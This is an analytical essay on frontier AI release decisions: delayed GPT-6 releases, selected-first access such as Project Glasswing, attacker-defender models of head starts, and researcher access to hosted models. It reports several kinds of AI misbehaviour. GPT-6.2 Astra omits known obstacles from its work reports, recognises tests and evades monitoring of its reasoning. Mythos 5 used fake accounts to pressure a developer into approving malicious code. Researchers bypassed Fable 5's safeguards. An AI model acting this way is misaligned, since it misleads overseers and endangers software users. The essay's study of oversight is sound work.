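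The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, just before DevDay, its event for software developers, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had other models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol was also on sale by November, judging by the prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to use for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failures. Withholding the model therefore meant selling other models and trying again, with most of the investment in training still usable.

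GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the first reports of the cancellation. Part of its testing resembled a working condition. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how this outside organisation tested the model for biological misuse:

- **26 October:** SecureBio got access to several versions, including some with safeguards switched off.
- **30 October:** It reported a gap. Without the separate filters, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening.
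- **6 November:** OpenAI supplied updated versions. The model now refused every request in that test, even without the filters.
- **13 November:** SecureBio delivered its final report, four days before the release.

The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the public would probably not have encountered the problem directly. But OpenAI had been relying on one layer of protection when it thought it had two. SecureBio found this in four days because OpenAI let it test the layers separately.

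The evidence on alignment, which was the reason for shelving the previous model, is less reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the models. On most alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released that met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

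These results make the alignment scores harder to trust. If a model behaves well when it recognises a test, passing is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The effect is like lowering the test's accuracy from 80% to 70%, which in the example cuts the value of waiting from 17 to 8. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests should become more misleading and the challenge harder as models improve. After looking at reactions to the released model, he wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it still seemed "pretty misaligned". This is one critic's impression, and he had said the same of GPT-6 Astra.

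The highlights compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, so they don't show how much it improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had shelved. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not quite met "the bar". Outsiders don't know where that bar was, so they can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it or OpenAI had changed it.

Of the five parts, OpenAI had tests and a real consequence for failing them. But outsiders could not check the standard, the company judged the alignment results itself, and nobody outside knew when it would decide again. Jackson thinks the decision was right but that a private company should not have made it.

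### Do conditions survive competition?

A developer can set a demanding condition and then abandon it when rivals pull ahead. The main evidence for this worry is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. Among the company's reasons, the one about rivals was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

The example with the rival gives this reason some support. If others are nearly certain to release an equally dangerous model, waiting alone achieves little. But Anthropic's new policy goes further, because it defaults to the weaker safeguards when the company is unsure what competitors are doing. In the example, waiting was the better option under uncertainty. At even odds that the rival would go ahead, waiting was worth 7.5 and releasing now was worth −10. This shows that uncertainty about rivals is not enough to justify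 the less cautious choice, but it does not show that Anthropic chose wrongly, because the numbers are invented and the policy concerns safeguards rather than release dates. Somebody has to estimate how likely rivals are to go ahead, and a company that wants to release has a reason to estimate high.

Conditions that depend on rivals can also lead to deadlock. Suppose two companies each promise to adopt stronger safeguards if the other does. Both could keep this promise forever without improving anything. One of them has to go first, or an outsider has to confirm that both are moving together. OpenAI proposes compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", and says it will advocate them even if the result is slower progress. Until something like that exists, each company decides for itself how far its rivals' behavior excuses its own.

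Competition did not prevent OpenAI from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and had a successor on the market within two months, whereas failure at Anthropic's highest thresholds meant something close to a halt. That may explain why the two companies acted differently. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but these fit the earlier argument that people find it easier to act on bad news when saying no leaves them a tolerable option. A developer that wants to stick to its condition should prepare that option in advance.

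## What is gained by giving selected users access first?

Giving selected users access first is one way to prepare a tolerable alternative to a full release. While few people have the model, early users can reveal faults in it or its safeguards. They can also use it to protect themselves and their customers before attackers get it. Two weeks may be enough to find a fault in a safeguard, but repairing widely used software takes months. An analyst therefore has to know the purpose of a limited-access stage before judging whether it is long enough.

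### From GPT-2 to hosted models

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts 264 days from the announcement of GPT-2 to the release of the largest model's weights.

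OpenAI shared the largest version of GPT-2 with research partners, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute, while the public had only smaller ones. The Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full 1.5-billion version 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. The Middlebury team showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

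Releasing GPT-2 in stages did little to keep its abilities from determined groups. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and other organisations released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

A developer that hosts its model no longer needs a smaller version for each stage of release. It can instead give more people access, or add functions such as fine-tuning once it has seen how people use the basic service.

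Giving selected users access first is easier to justify when a dangerous ability improves sharply and the developer doesn't trust its own safeguards, which was Anthropic's position in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, while the public models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 38.1 and 40.7. There are good reasons not to stage every release. Staging may add little when a model is only a small advance, because people can already do most of what it offers. It also seems unnecessary if the developer has tested the model thoroughly and its safeguards withstand attack.

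### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

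The partners soon found more flaws than people could repair. In its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

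Many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for repairs, which explains part of the shortfall. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without a public notice. But the company acknowledged that the model was adding work to an overloaded system.

Meanwhile, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The comparison is loose, because these companies were repairing their own code and Anthropic doesn't say how serious the flaws were. But it suggests that a weaker model can help fix many flaws when its users control the code.

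On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further partners in more than 15 countries. It is hard to measure how much safer the programme made its members because, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* points out, Anthropic did not choose the launch partners at random. Large technology companies might have found and repaired more flaws than others even without the model.

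### The government steps in

Anthropic gave the public access sooner than its April announcement had suggested. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

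Three days later, a government order barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same, and that recalling models for such narrow failures would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process.

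Anthropic stands to benefit from this argument, but some outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those other public models pose, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product*, an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in 2026.

Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it ended access for everyone. A developer that wants the option of restricting access to selected users later has to build identity checks beforehand.

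On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with an additional filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before. For five days, some selected users had Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public still could not use Fable 5. This order makes sense if the vetting works, because safeguards matter less when the users are trustworthy.

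Also on 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), a later version of the AP story, reported that the government had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials were still working out the process.

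OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether the safeguards limited misuse and still let legitimate users work efficiently. It also objected to making government-approved access the long-term default, because this kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The public launch followed on 9 July. The AI news site The Decoder reported that the Commerce Department had approved the launch after further tests, although no binding standards for such releases existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

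The preview lasted 13 days. That was evidently long enough to change the model or its safeguards, but maintainers needed about two weeks to patch a typical serious flaw. Defenders would therefore have gained almost no head start, and OpenAI had not presented the preview as a way to give them one.

### A race between attacker and defender

How long should a head start be? In July 2026, Landolt and colleagues tried to answer this with a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The defender wants to repair a software flaw before the attacker exploits it. The game works as follows:

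1. The lab chooses a window of between 0 and 48 weekly rounds. With a window of 0, everyone gets the new model at once. The lab can also withhold it from both sides.
2. If the lab chooses a window, the defender gets the new model immediately. The attacker has only the previous model until the window ends.
3. Each week, the defender attempts one step: finding the flaw, writing a patch, testing it or shipping it. The attacker tries to find the flaw and then build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from the patch to the flaw.
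4. An attacker with an exploit can do damage every week. The damage falls as users install the patch, which takes nine weeks to reach everyone.
5. The lab works out what would happen under each window if both sides played as well as possible. It picks the window that is best for the defender after subtracting a cost for each week of delay.

Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the estimated chance of finding the flaw is 22% a week, so finding it takes about 4.5 weeks on average (1/0.22). Adding up the average times for each step gives the totals below for a single flaw. These totals don't account for an attacker working backwards from a patch, and they apply only if the window lasts long enough.

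| Who has Mythos Preview? | Attacker's average time to an exploit | Defender's average time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to both sides speeds up the defender by three weeks and the attacker by more than four and a half weeks. On average, the defender finishes first only with early access.

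Landolt and colleagues studied four steps from one model to the next, such as from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. For each step, they drew 150 sets of success rates from the range of their estimates and solved the game again for each set. Early access for the defender was the best policy in 80% to 95% of draws. For Mythos Preview, it was best in 95% of draws, with a median window of 12 rounds and 23% fewer attacks than under immediate public release. For the smaller advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it was best in 80% of draws and prevented 14% of attacks. This partly supports the doubt about small advances, since the gain was smaller but still present.

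In the game, the best window for Mythos Preview rises to 24 rounds, or about 168 days, if there are two flaws to repair instead of one. Glasswing partners had thousands of flaws to repair. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after Glasswing was announced, although some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. In the game, a patch reaches all its users within nine weeks only if it ships on the first day. But as long as Fable 5's safeguards held, attackers didn't get the model's full hacking abilities.

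The success rates come from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1. Each played a role, such as a malware specialist, and estimated the rates from test results and developers' reports. The 95% therefore means that the panel's disagreements rarely changed the answer, but an error shared by all five would not show up in it. Landolt and colleagues also had to choose a value for the cost of delay because there are no public data on it. A higher value makes the best window shorter.

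A more serious weakness is the assumption that the attacker stays one model behind throughout the window. Real attackers might steal the new model, buy access from someone who has it, or switch to a rival's model that is just as good.

### The chance that defenders finish in time

Commey's model, also from July 2026, lets attackers find a substitute at any time. A head start works only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers have a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is:

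μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ (lambda) is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. A rate of 2.5 a year means an average wait of 1/2.5 years, or about five months. The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that the two sides progress independently.

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The same assumptions give the chances of the other two outcomes.

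| Deployment rate μ | Substitute rate λ | Window | Defenders finish first | Attackers find a substitute first | Window closes before either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 months | 8% | 60% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% | 88% | 1% |

In the first row, a longer window would help because the window often closes too early. In the last row, it would achieve almost nothing, because even an endless window would give defenders only a one-in-nine chance of success. Starting from the first row, doubling the window to six months raises the chance of success from 42% to 60%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 65%. A developer might therefore do better to pay for people who write and test patches than to extend the window. In Landolt and colleagues' game, too, writing and testing patches were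 the abilities that most affected the defender's result.

Commey chose these rates for illustration. Evidence on the real rates is thin, but it suggests substitutes can arrive quickly. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was already competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though OpenAI released Sol with safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models performed like American models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. None of these gaps measures how long a particular attacker needs to obtain and use a model.

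Commey recommends tying the early-access window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. For Glasswing, this would have meant checking how many of the reported flaws maintainers had fixed and how many users had installed the fixes. The count of 10,000 flaws found gives little information about either.

The formula also changes the original worked example. In that example, giving selected users access first cut the expected harm from 4,000p to 1,000p, where p is the chance of disaster under general release. Suppose the head start reduces the harm only if defenders finish in time.

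| Chance that defenders finish in time | Expected harm | Selected-first access is the best option if p is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000p | between 0.33% and 9% |
| 70% | 1,900p | between 0.48% and 4.7% |
| 42% | 2,740p | between 0.79% and 3.3% |
| 11% | 3,670p | never |

The benefits are 90 in all four rows, although waiting a year would reduce them more than waiting three months. Even so, at 11% the developer should always choose either general release or withholding. Selected-first access belongs on the list of options, but an analyst who assumes that it works will recommend it far too often.

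### Who is left out?

The first Glasswing partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic added some in its June expansion, but it still had only about 200 partners. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

People outside the group still benefit when a partner repairs software they use, and Anthropic chose many partners for that reason. But these users have to install the patch. A hospital that takes months to update its computers may become easier to attack, because the published patch helps attackers find the flaw. Landolt and colleagues note that working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to take days or weeks and can now take hours. Early access may therefore protect people who update quickly while putting those who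 can't at greater risk.

Excluding foreigners creates a similar problem. When Mythos 5 returned in June, only American organisations had it at first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. American companies use software maintained abroad, so a foreign maintainer without access can leave Americans exposed too.

OpenAI has tried a broader approach. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks users' identities and has expanded to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The paper contrasts this with a small closed group, where the public can't tell whether a model has reduced total security work, shifted it to maintainers or produced a private backlog of flaws. A broader programme gives independent groups more chances to report what happened. It is also harder to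 police, so a developer might give most participants a model with fewer dangerous abilities.

### Who should choose the early users?

Anthropic looked for partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if somebody attacked it. For most of the June group, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to rank possible harm, but it favours large organisations, which can also afford good security staff. The model may make more difference to a small team that maintains an important program and has no security expert.

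A security company with early access can offer its customers something that a competitor without access can't. The developer also has commercial reasons to favour big customers and business partners when it selects users, even if it tries to choose fairly.

These problems remain when the government selects the users. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the Trump administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials may know more than a developer about threats to national security, but if they decide who gets access, companies that want it may have a reason to stay on good terms with them. If the government doesn't publish its criteria, an organisation it turns down can't know what to change, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats similar organisations alike.

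*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose early users. The board would let a wider range of people examine a model, and would protect outside auditors, who might otherwise soften their criticism for fear of losing access. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. By October it had partly moved from invitations to applications, with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify, though Anthropic still decides who does.

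### Leaks from selected users

A larger group of selected users protects more software but gives attackers more people to rob, bribe or impersonate. Commey's model leaves out leaks from these users, but an analyst can include them by adding their rate to λ. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a 1% chance per year of letting attackers use the model. Fifty users would then add about 0.5 to λ, and 200 would add about 2.

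| Partners | Chance of success, 3-month window | Chance of success, 1-year window |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 42% | 70% |
| 50 | 40% | 62% |
| 200 | 34% | 46% |

Leaks reduce the benefit of a long window much more than that of a short one. A developer that wants 200 partners might start with a few dozen and add the rest near the end of the window, once the first group has shipped its most important patches. Adding the later partners sooner can still be worthwhile if they protect enough extra software, a benefit the formula doesn't count.

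Whether a developer can contain a leak also depends on what leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, which permanently ended the staging. A developer can close a partner's account on a hosted model if somebody notices that attackers have taken it over. But closing the account won't recover a list of unpatched flaws that the attackers have already copied, so partners need to guard what the model finds as carefully as their access to it.

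## What can hosted access and structured access for researchers achieve?

Closing a partner's account after a leak cuts off access only if the model runs on the developer's servers. Hosting gives the developer several such controls, but each also depends on something besides hosting.

| Control | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | Records of requests, and people or programs that can spot misuse in them | Users spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests |
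| Limiting use | Rules that software can enforce, such as a cap on requests | Users lie about their purpose |
| Updating safeguards | Staff who hear of a weakness and can repair it quickly | Attackers already have the answers they wanted |
| Suspending users | Knowing who is behind an account | The same people open a new account |
| Withdrawing the model | Managers who will accept lost revenue and angry customers | Users switch to a substitute |

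A developer that hosts its model can act against misuse after release. OpenAI (2024) reported in a comment to the American government that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI could do this only because it hosted the models. The example doesn't show how many groups it missed.

A developer gives up some control if it lets a cloud company host the model, because the two companies must then agree on who reads the records and who can close an account.

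### What still leaks from a hosted model

Users can train their own model on the answers they receive. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes how other groups cheaply improved weaker models by fine-tuning them on a stronger model's outputs. The imitation may fall well short of the original, but its owner can run it without the original's filters or monitoring. A cap on requests slows imitation, but it also hinders honest researchers, who may need thousands of answers to reach a reliable result.

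Thieves can also steal the weights, which removes all the controls in the table at once. Each interface a developer opens to outsiders gives attackers another target. Some interfaces also expose the model's internal calculations, and Bucknall and Trager warn that someone who sees enough of these can approximately reconstruct the weights.

### Four things that "API access" can mean

Before a model writes each token, it computes a series of intermediate values called activations, and uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token. An API can return only the finished text, or it can include some of these activations and probabilities. It can also let the model use tools, such as a web browser, or let users fine-tune the model.

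| Form of access | What it is useful for | What it adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Everyday use, and tests of how the model behaves | Harmful answers, and material for imitations |
| Tools | Longer tasks, and tests of what the model does when it can act | The model can do damage itself, for instance by attacking a website |
| Fine-tuning | Specialised products, and tests for abilities that refusals hide | Users can train the refusals away |
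| Internal signals | Precise measurements, and research into how the model works | Rivals can learn about the design, or even reconstruct the weights |

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only text and asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never getting that answer, and would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

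*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators see the model's output, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and some internal signals, and white-box access reveals all of them. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input).

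Access can differ in the version of the model evaluators get, as well as in depth. Charnock and colleagues count access to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, as black-box access. But a malicious user could do more harm with this version than with a few internal signals from the ordinary one. An option that gives researchers "API access" therefore has to specify both the form of access and the version of the model.

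### From structured access to researchers' needs

Toby Shevlane introduced structured access in *Structured access* (2022), when many developers either published a model or shared nothing. Shevlane proposed that developers let people interact with a model at arm's length, under two kinds of control. The first restricts how people use the model, and the second stops them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or copying it. A text-only API provides both, although users may still be able to imitate the model. Fine-tuning makes the second control harder to maintain because it lets users modify the model, so the developer has to check the modified version too.

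Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* proposes that developers give researchers more than a text-only API. Special logins could give researchers deeper access than customers have. Researchers could also get copies of the model from earlier in training, or submit code that analyses a model and receive the results without seeing the weights. Sastry's *Beyond "Release" vs. "Not Release"* had earlier compared submitting code in this way to how researchers study confidential health records.

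Bucknall and Trager asked how much access researchers need. They collected 66 safety papers, starting with publications since 2020 from five AI organisations and adding papers that cited them. For each paper, they recorded how the researchers had accessed the model.

| Research area | Model built by the researchers' organisation | API | Openly available model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
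| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (withstanding attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A third of the evaluation papers relied on an API alone, but none of the alignment or interpretability papers did. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based at universities, said access largely determined which projects they took on. Eight complained that developers didn't provide enough information about their models. One published explanation of a model's odd behaviour became irrelevant when its author learned the developer had not used the training method the explanation assumed.

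Bucknall and Trager conclude that researchers should get minimally sufficient access, meaning the least access that allows them to do the proposed work. They recommend a separate "research API" with five features:

- information about each model and its training
- the probabilities behind its answers
- older versions that stay available
- fine-tuning
- sets of related models, for example of different sizes

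Researchers who are more trusted would get access to the more sensitive features. Bucknall and Trager left out direct access to activations and weights because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature.

The papers show what researchers did with the access they had, so they leave out projects that nobody could start. The interviews fill part of this gap, but 12 people can't represent a field. The study also predates models that work on their own for hours with tools. Bucknall and Trager suspected that tests of behaviour might not be enough for models that use tools, so their list is probably a minimum today.

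### What researchers can get in 2025 and 2026

Most outside researchers can get a discount on API access. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of API credit for its public models. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a grant, usually also of $1,000, that doesn't cover unreleased models or fine-tuning. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million tokens of output, according to Solaiman and colleagues. At that price, 30,000 answers of 500 tokens each cost $225, so a $1,000 grant would pay for about four tests like the one described above.

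Both companies hold these researchers to their normal rules of use, which is a problem for anyone studying whether a model can be made to break those rules. Anthropic can exempt researchers who already work closely with its staff, and it refers others to a programme that pays for reports of jailbreaks. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if it suspends them by mistake. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that few developers had adequate appeals processes, and that fear of legal trouble might still discourage research.

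Safeguards meant to stop criminals can also block researchers. In the comments on *Model access for third parties*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one researcher called the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's models "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI. Others had no trouble, so the problem seems to depend on the subject of the research.

Fine-tuning is available for some models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found in November 2025 that Google offered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI offered it for several models dated April 2025. Anthropic offered it only as a preview, through Amazon's cloud service.

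Fellowships provide money and mentors, but not necessarily deeper access. OpenAI (2026) is running a fellowship for outside safety researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. According to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness*, the fellows don't get access to OpenAI's own systems and work mainly with public APIs and open models. Fellows in Anthropic's programme study questions that Anthropic considers a priority. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published their work.

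*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few had early or privileged access. Even those few may have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, including versions without safeguards.

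Under the code, evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. In practice, access varies by company and model. According to the comments on *Model access for third parties*, the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, while Apollo could use Fable 5 only with strict filters on AI research.

Government evaluators can't count on access either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 but declined to submit it to the UK institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold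 new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

Ordinary researchers still lack most of the research API that Bucknall and Trager recommended. A few evaluators have more access than that API would have offered, but they can lose this access with the next model.

### An option in its own right, and a way to learn

Giving access only to researchers can be the best option for a very dangerous model. In the original worked example, general release was worth 100 − 4,000p, where p was the chance of disaster. Suppose researcher-only access brings 6% of the benefits, perhaps through better safeguards for other models, and 1% of the expected harm. It is then worth 6 − 40p, which is better than general release, selected-first access and withholding when p is between 8.75% and 15%. Without this option, the developer would withhold the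 model if p were 9% or higher.

Researchers can also improve the estimate of p used to decide on a wider release. Suppose, as in the section on waiting, that p is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, and that each month of delay loses 10 in benefits. The developer releases the model if it passes the safety evaluation. The error rates below are invented.

| Access for evaluators | Time | Dangerous models passed | Safer models failed | Value |
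|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | One week | 50% | 10% | 9 |
| Deeper access | Four weeks | 10% | 10% | 26 |

Releasing without an evaluation is worth −10, so even the quick evaluation is useful. The deeper evaluation is better despite the longer wait, if the extra access adds less than about 17 in expected harm, for instance through leaks. Real error rates are hard to measure because nobody knows how many dangers a test has missed. But the example supports Charnock and colleagues' suggestion that the deepest access may suit models with a sudden jump in ability and cases where the release decision depends on the results.

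Sometimes the missing information is about how the model works internally. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a test by the UK institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. They may have been trained better, or the models may have recognised the test.

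More tests of the same kind can't easily show which explanation is right, since both predict good behaviour in tests. Internal signals might help, and Charnock and colleagues cite work that searches models for representations of honesty and lying. In 2023, though, the interpretability researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed did not think such methods could yet support confident claims about safety.

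### Should the developer choose its own critics?

Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Developers can also influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish. In the LessWrong discussion, someone who develops METR's methods was unsure how much METR could reveal about its access, but expected METR to mention any serious gap in its published evaluation.

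One remedy is to let someone other than the developer decide. Shevlane suggested a neutral third party, and Bucknall and Trager suggested a board independent of the company's own research. Brundage and colleagues want governments to supervise accredited private auditors, who would disclose their financial ties. These arrangements work only if the developer is required to cooperate. The EU code commits its signatories to "appropriate" access, but *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British think tank RUSI, reports that the roughly 40 experts at a May 2026 meeting had no shared working definition of access.

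Developers have security reasons to be selective. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* says that evaluators may keep their access indefinitely because there is no standard procedure for ending it. An end date for each account would be an easy improvement. Charnock and colleagues also recommend keeping the weights on the developer's servers and recording what evaluators do.

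### Privacy, continuity and power

Monitoring protects the public by examining what users do, even when their work is confidential. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own hardware can keep their data private and the model unchanged. Users of a hosted model can suddenly find that the version has changed or that the model is unavailable, as Anthropic's customers did in June. An unannounced change can also make a scientific result impossible to reproduce.

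A developer can reduce these drawbacks by keeping old versions available to researchers and deleting records after a fixed period. But deletion makes misuse that unfolds slowly harder to detect. Technical methods that protect privacy are promising, although Charnock and colleagues think they need to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale.

Hosted access also lets one company decide what everyone else may do with a model. *Model access for third parties* adds that the company's own staff may have much stronger models than outsiders. It uses an AI Futures Project forecast in which AI speeds up software research 84-fold by February 2029. Outsiders whose models were three months older would get only a ninefold speed-up. The author thinks this overstates the gap, because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less. The post also called it plausible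 that the Mythos generation would be the last that companies released widely, but OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on sale. Wider hosted access narrows the gap in ability, but the company can still withdraw that access.

### Research that an API can't support

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because it carries less risk than deeper access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more. Both can be right, because black-box access can be an appropriate minimum without being enough for a rigorous audit.

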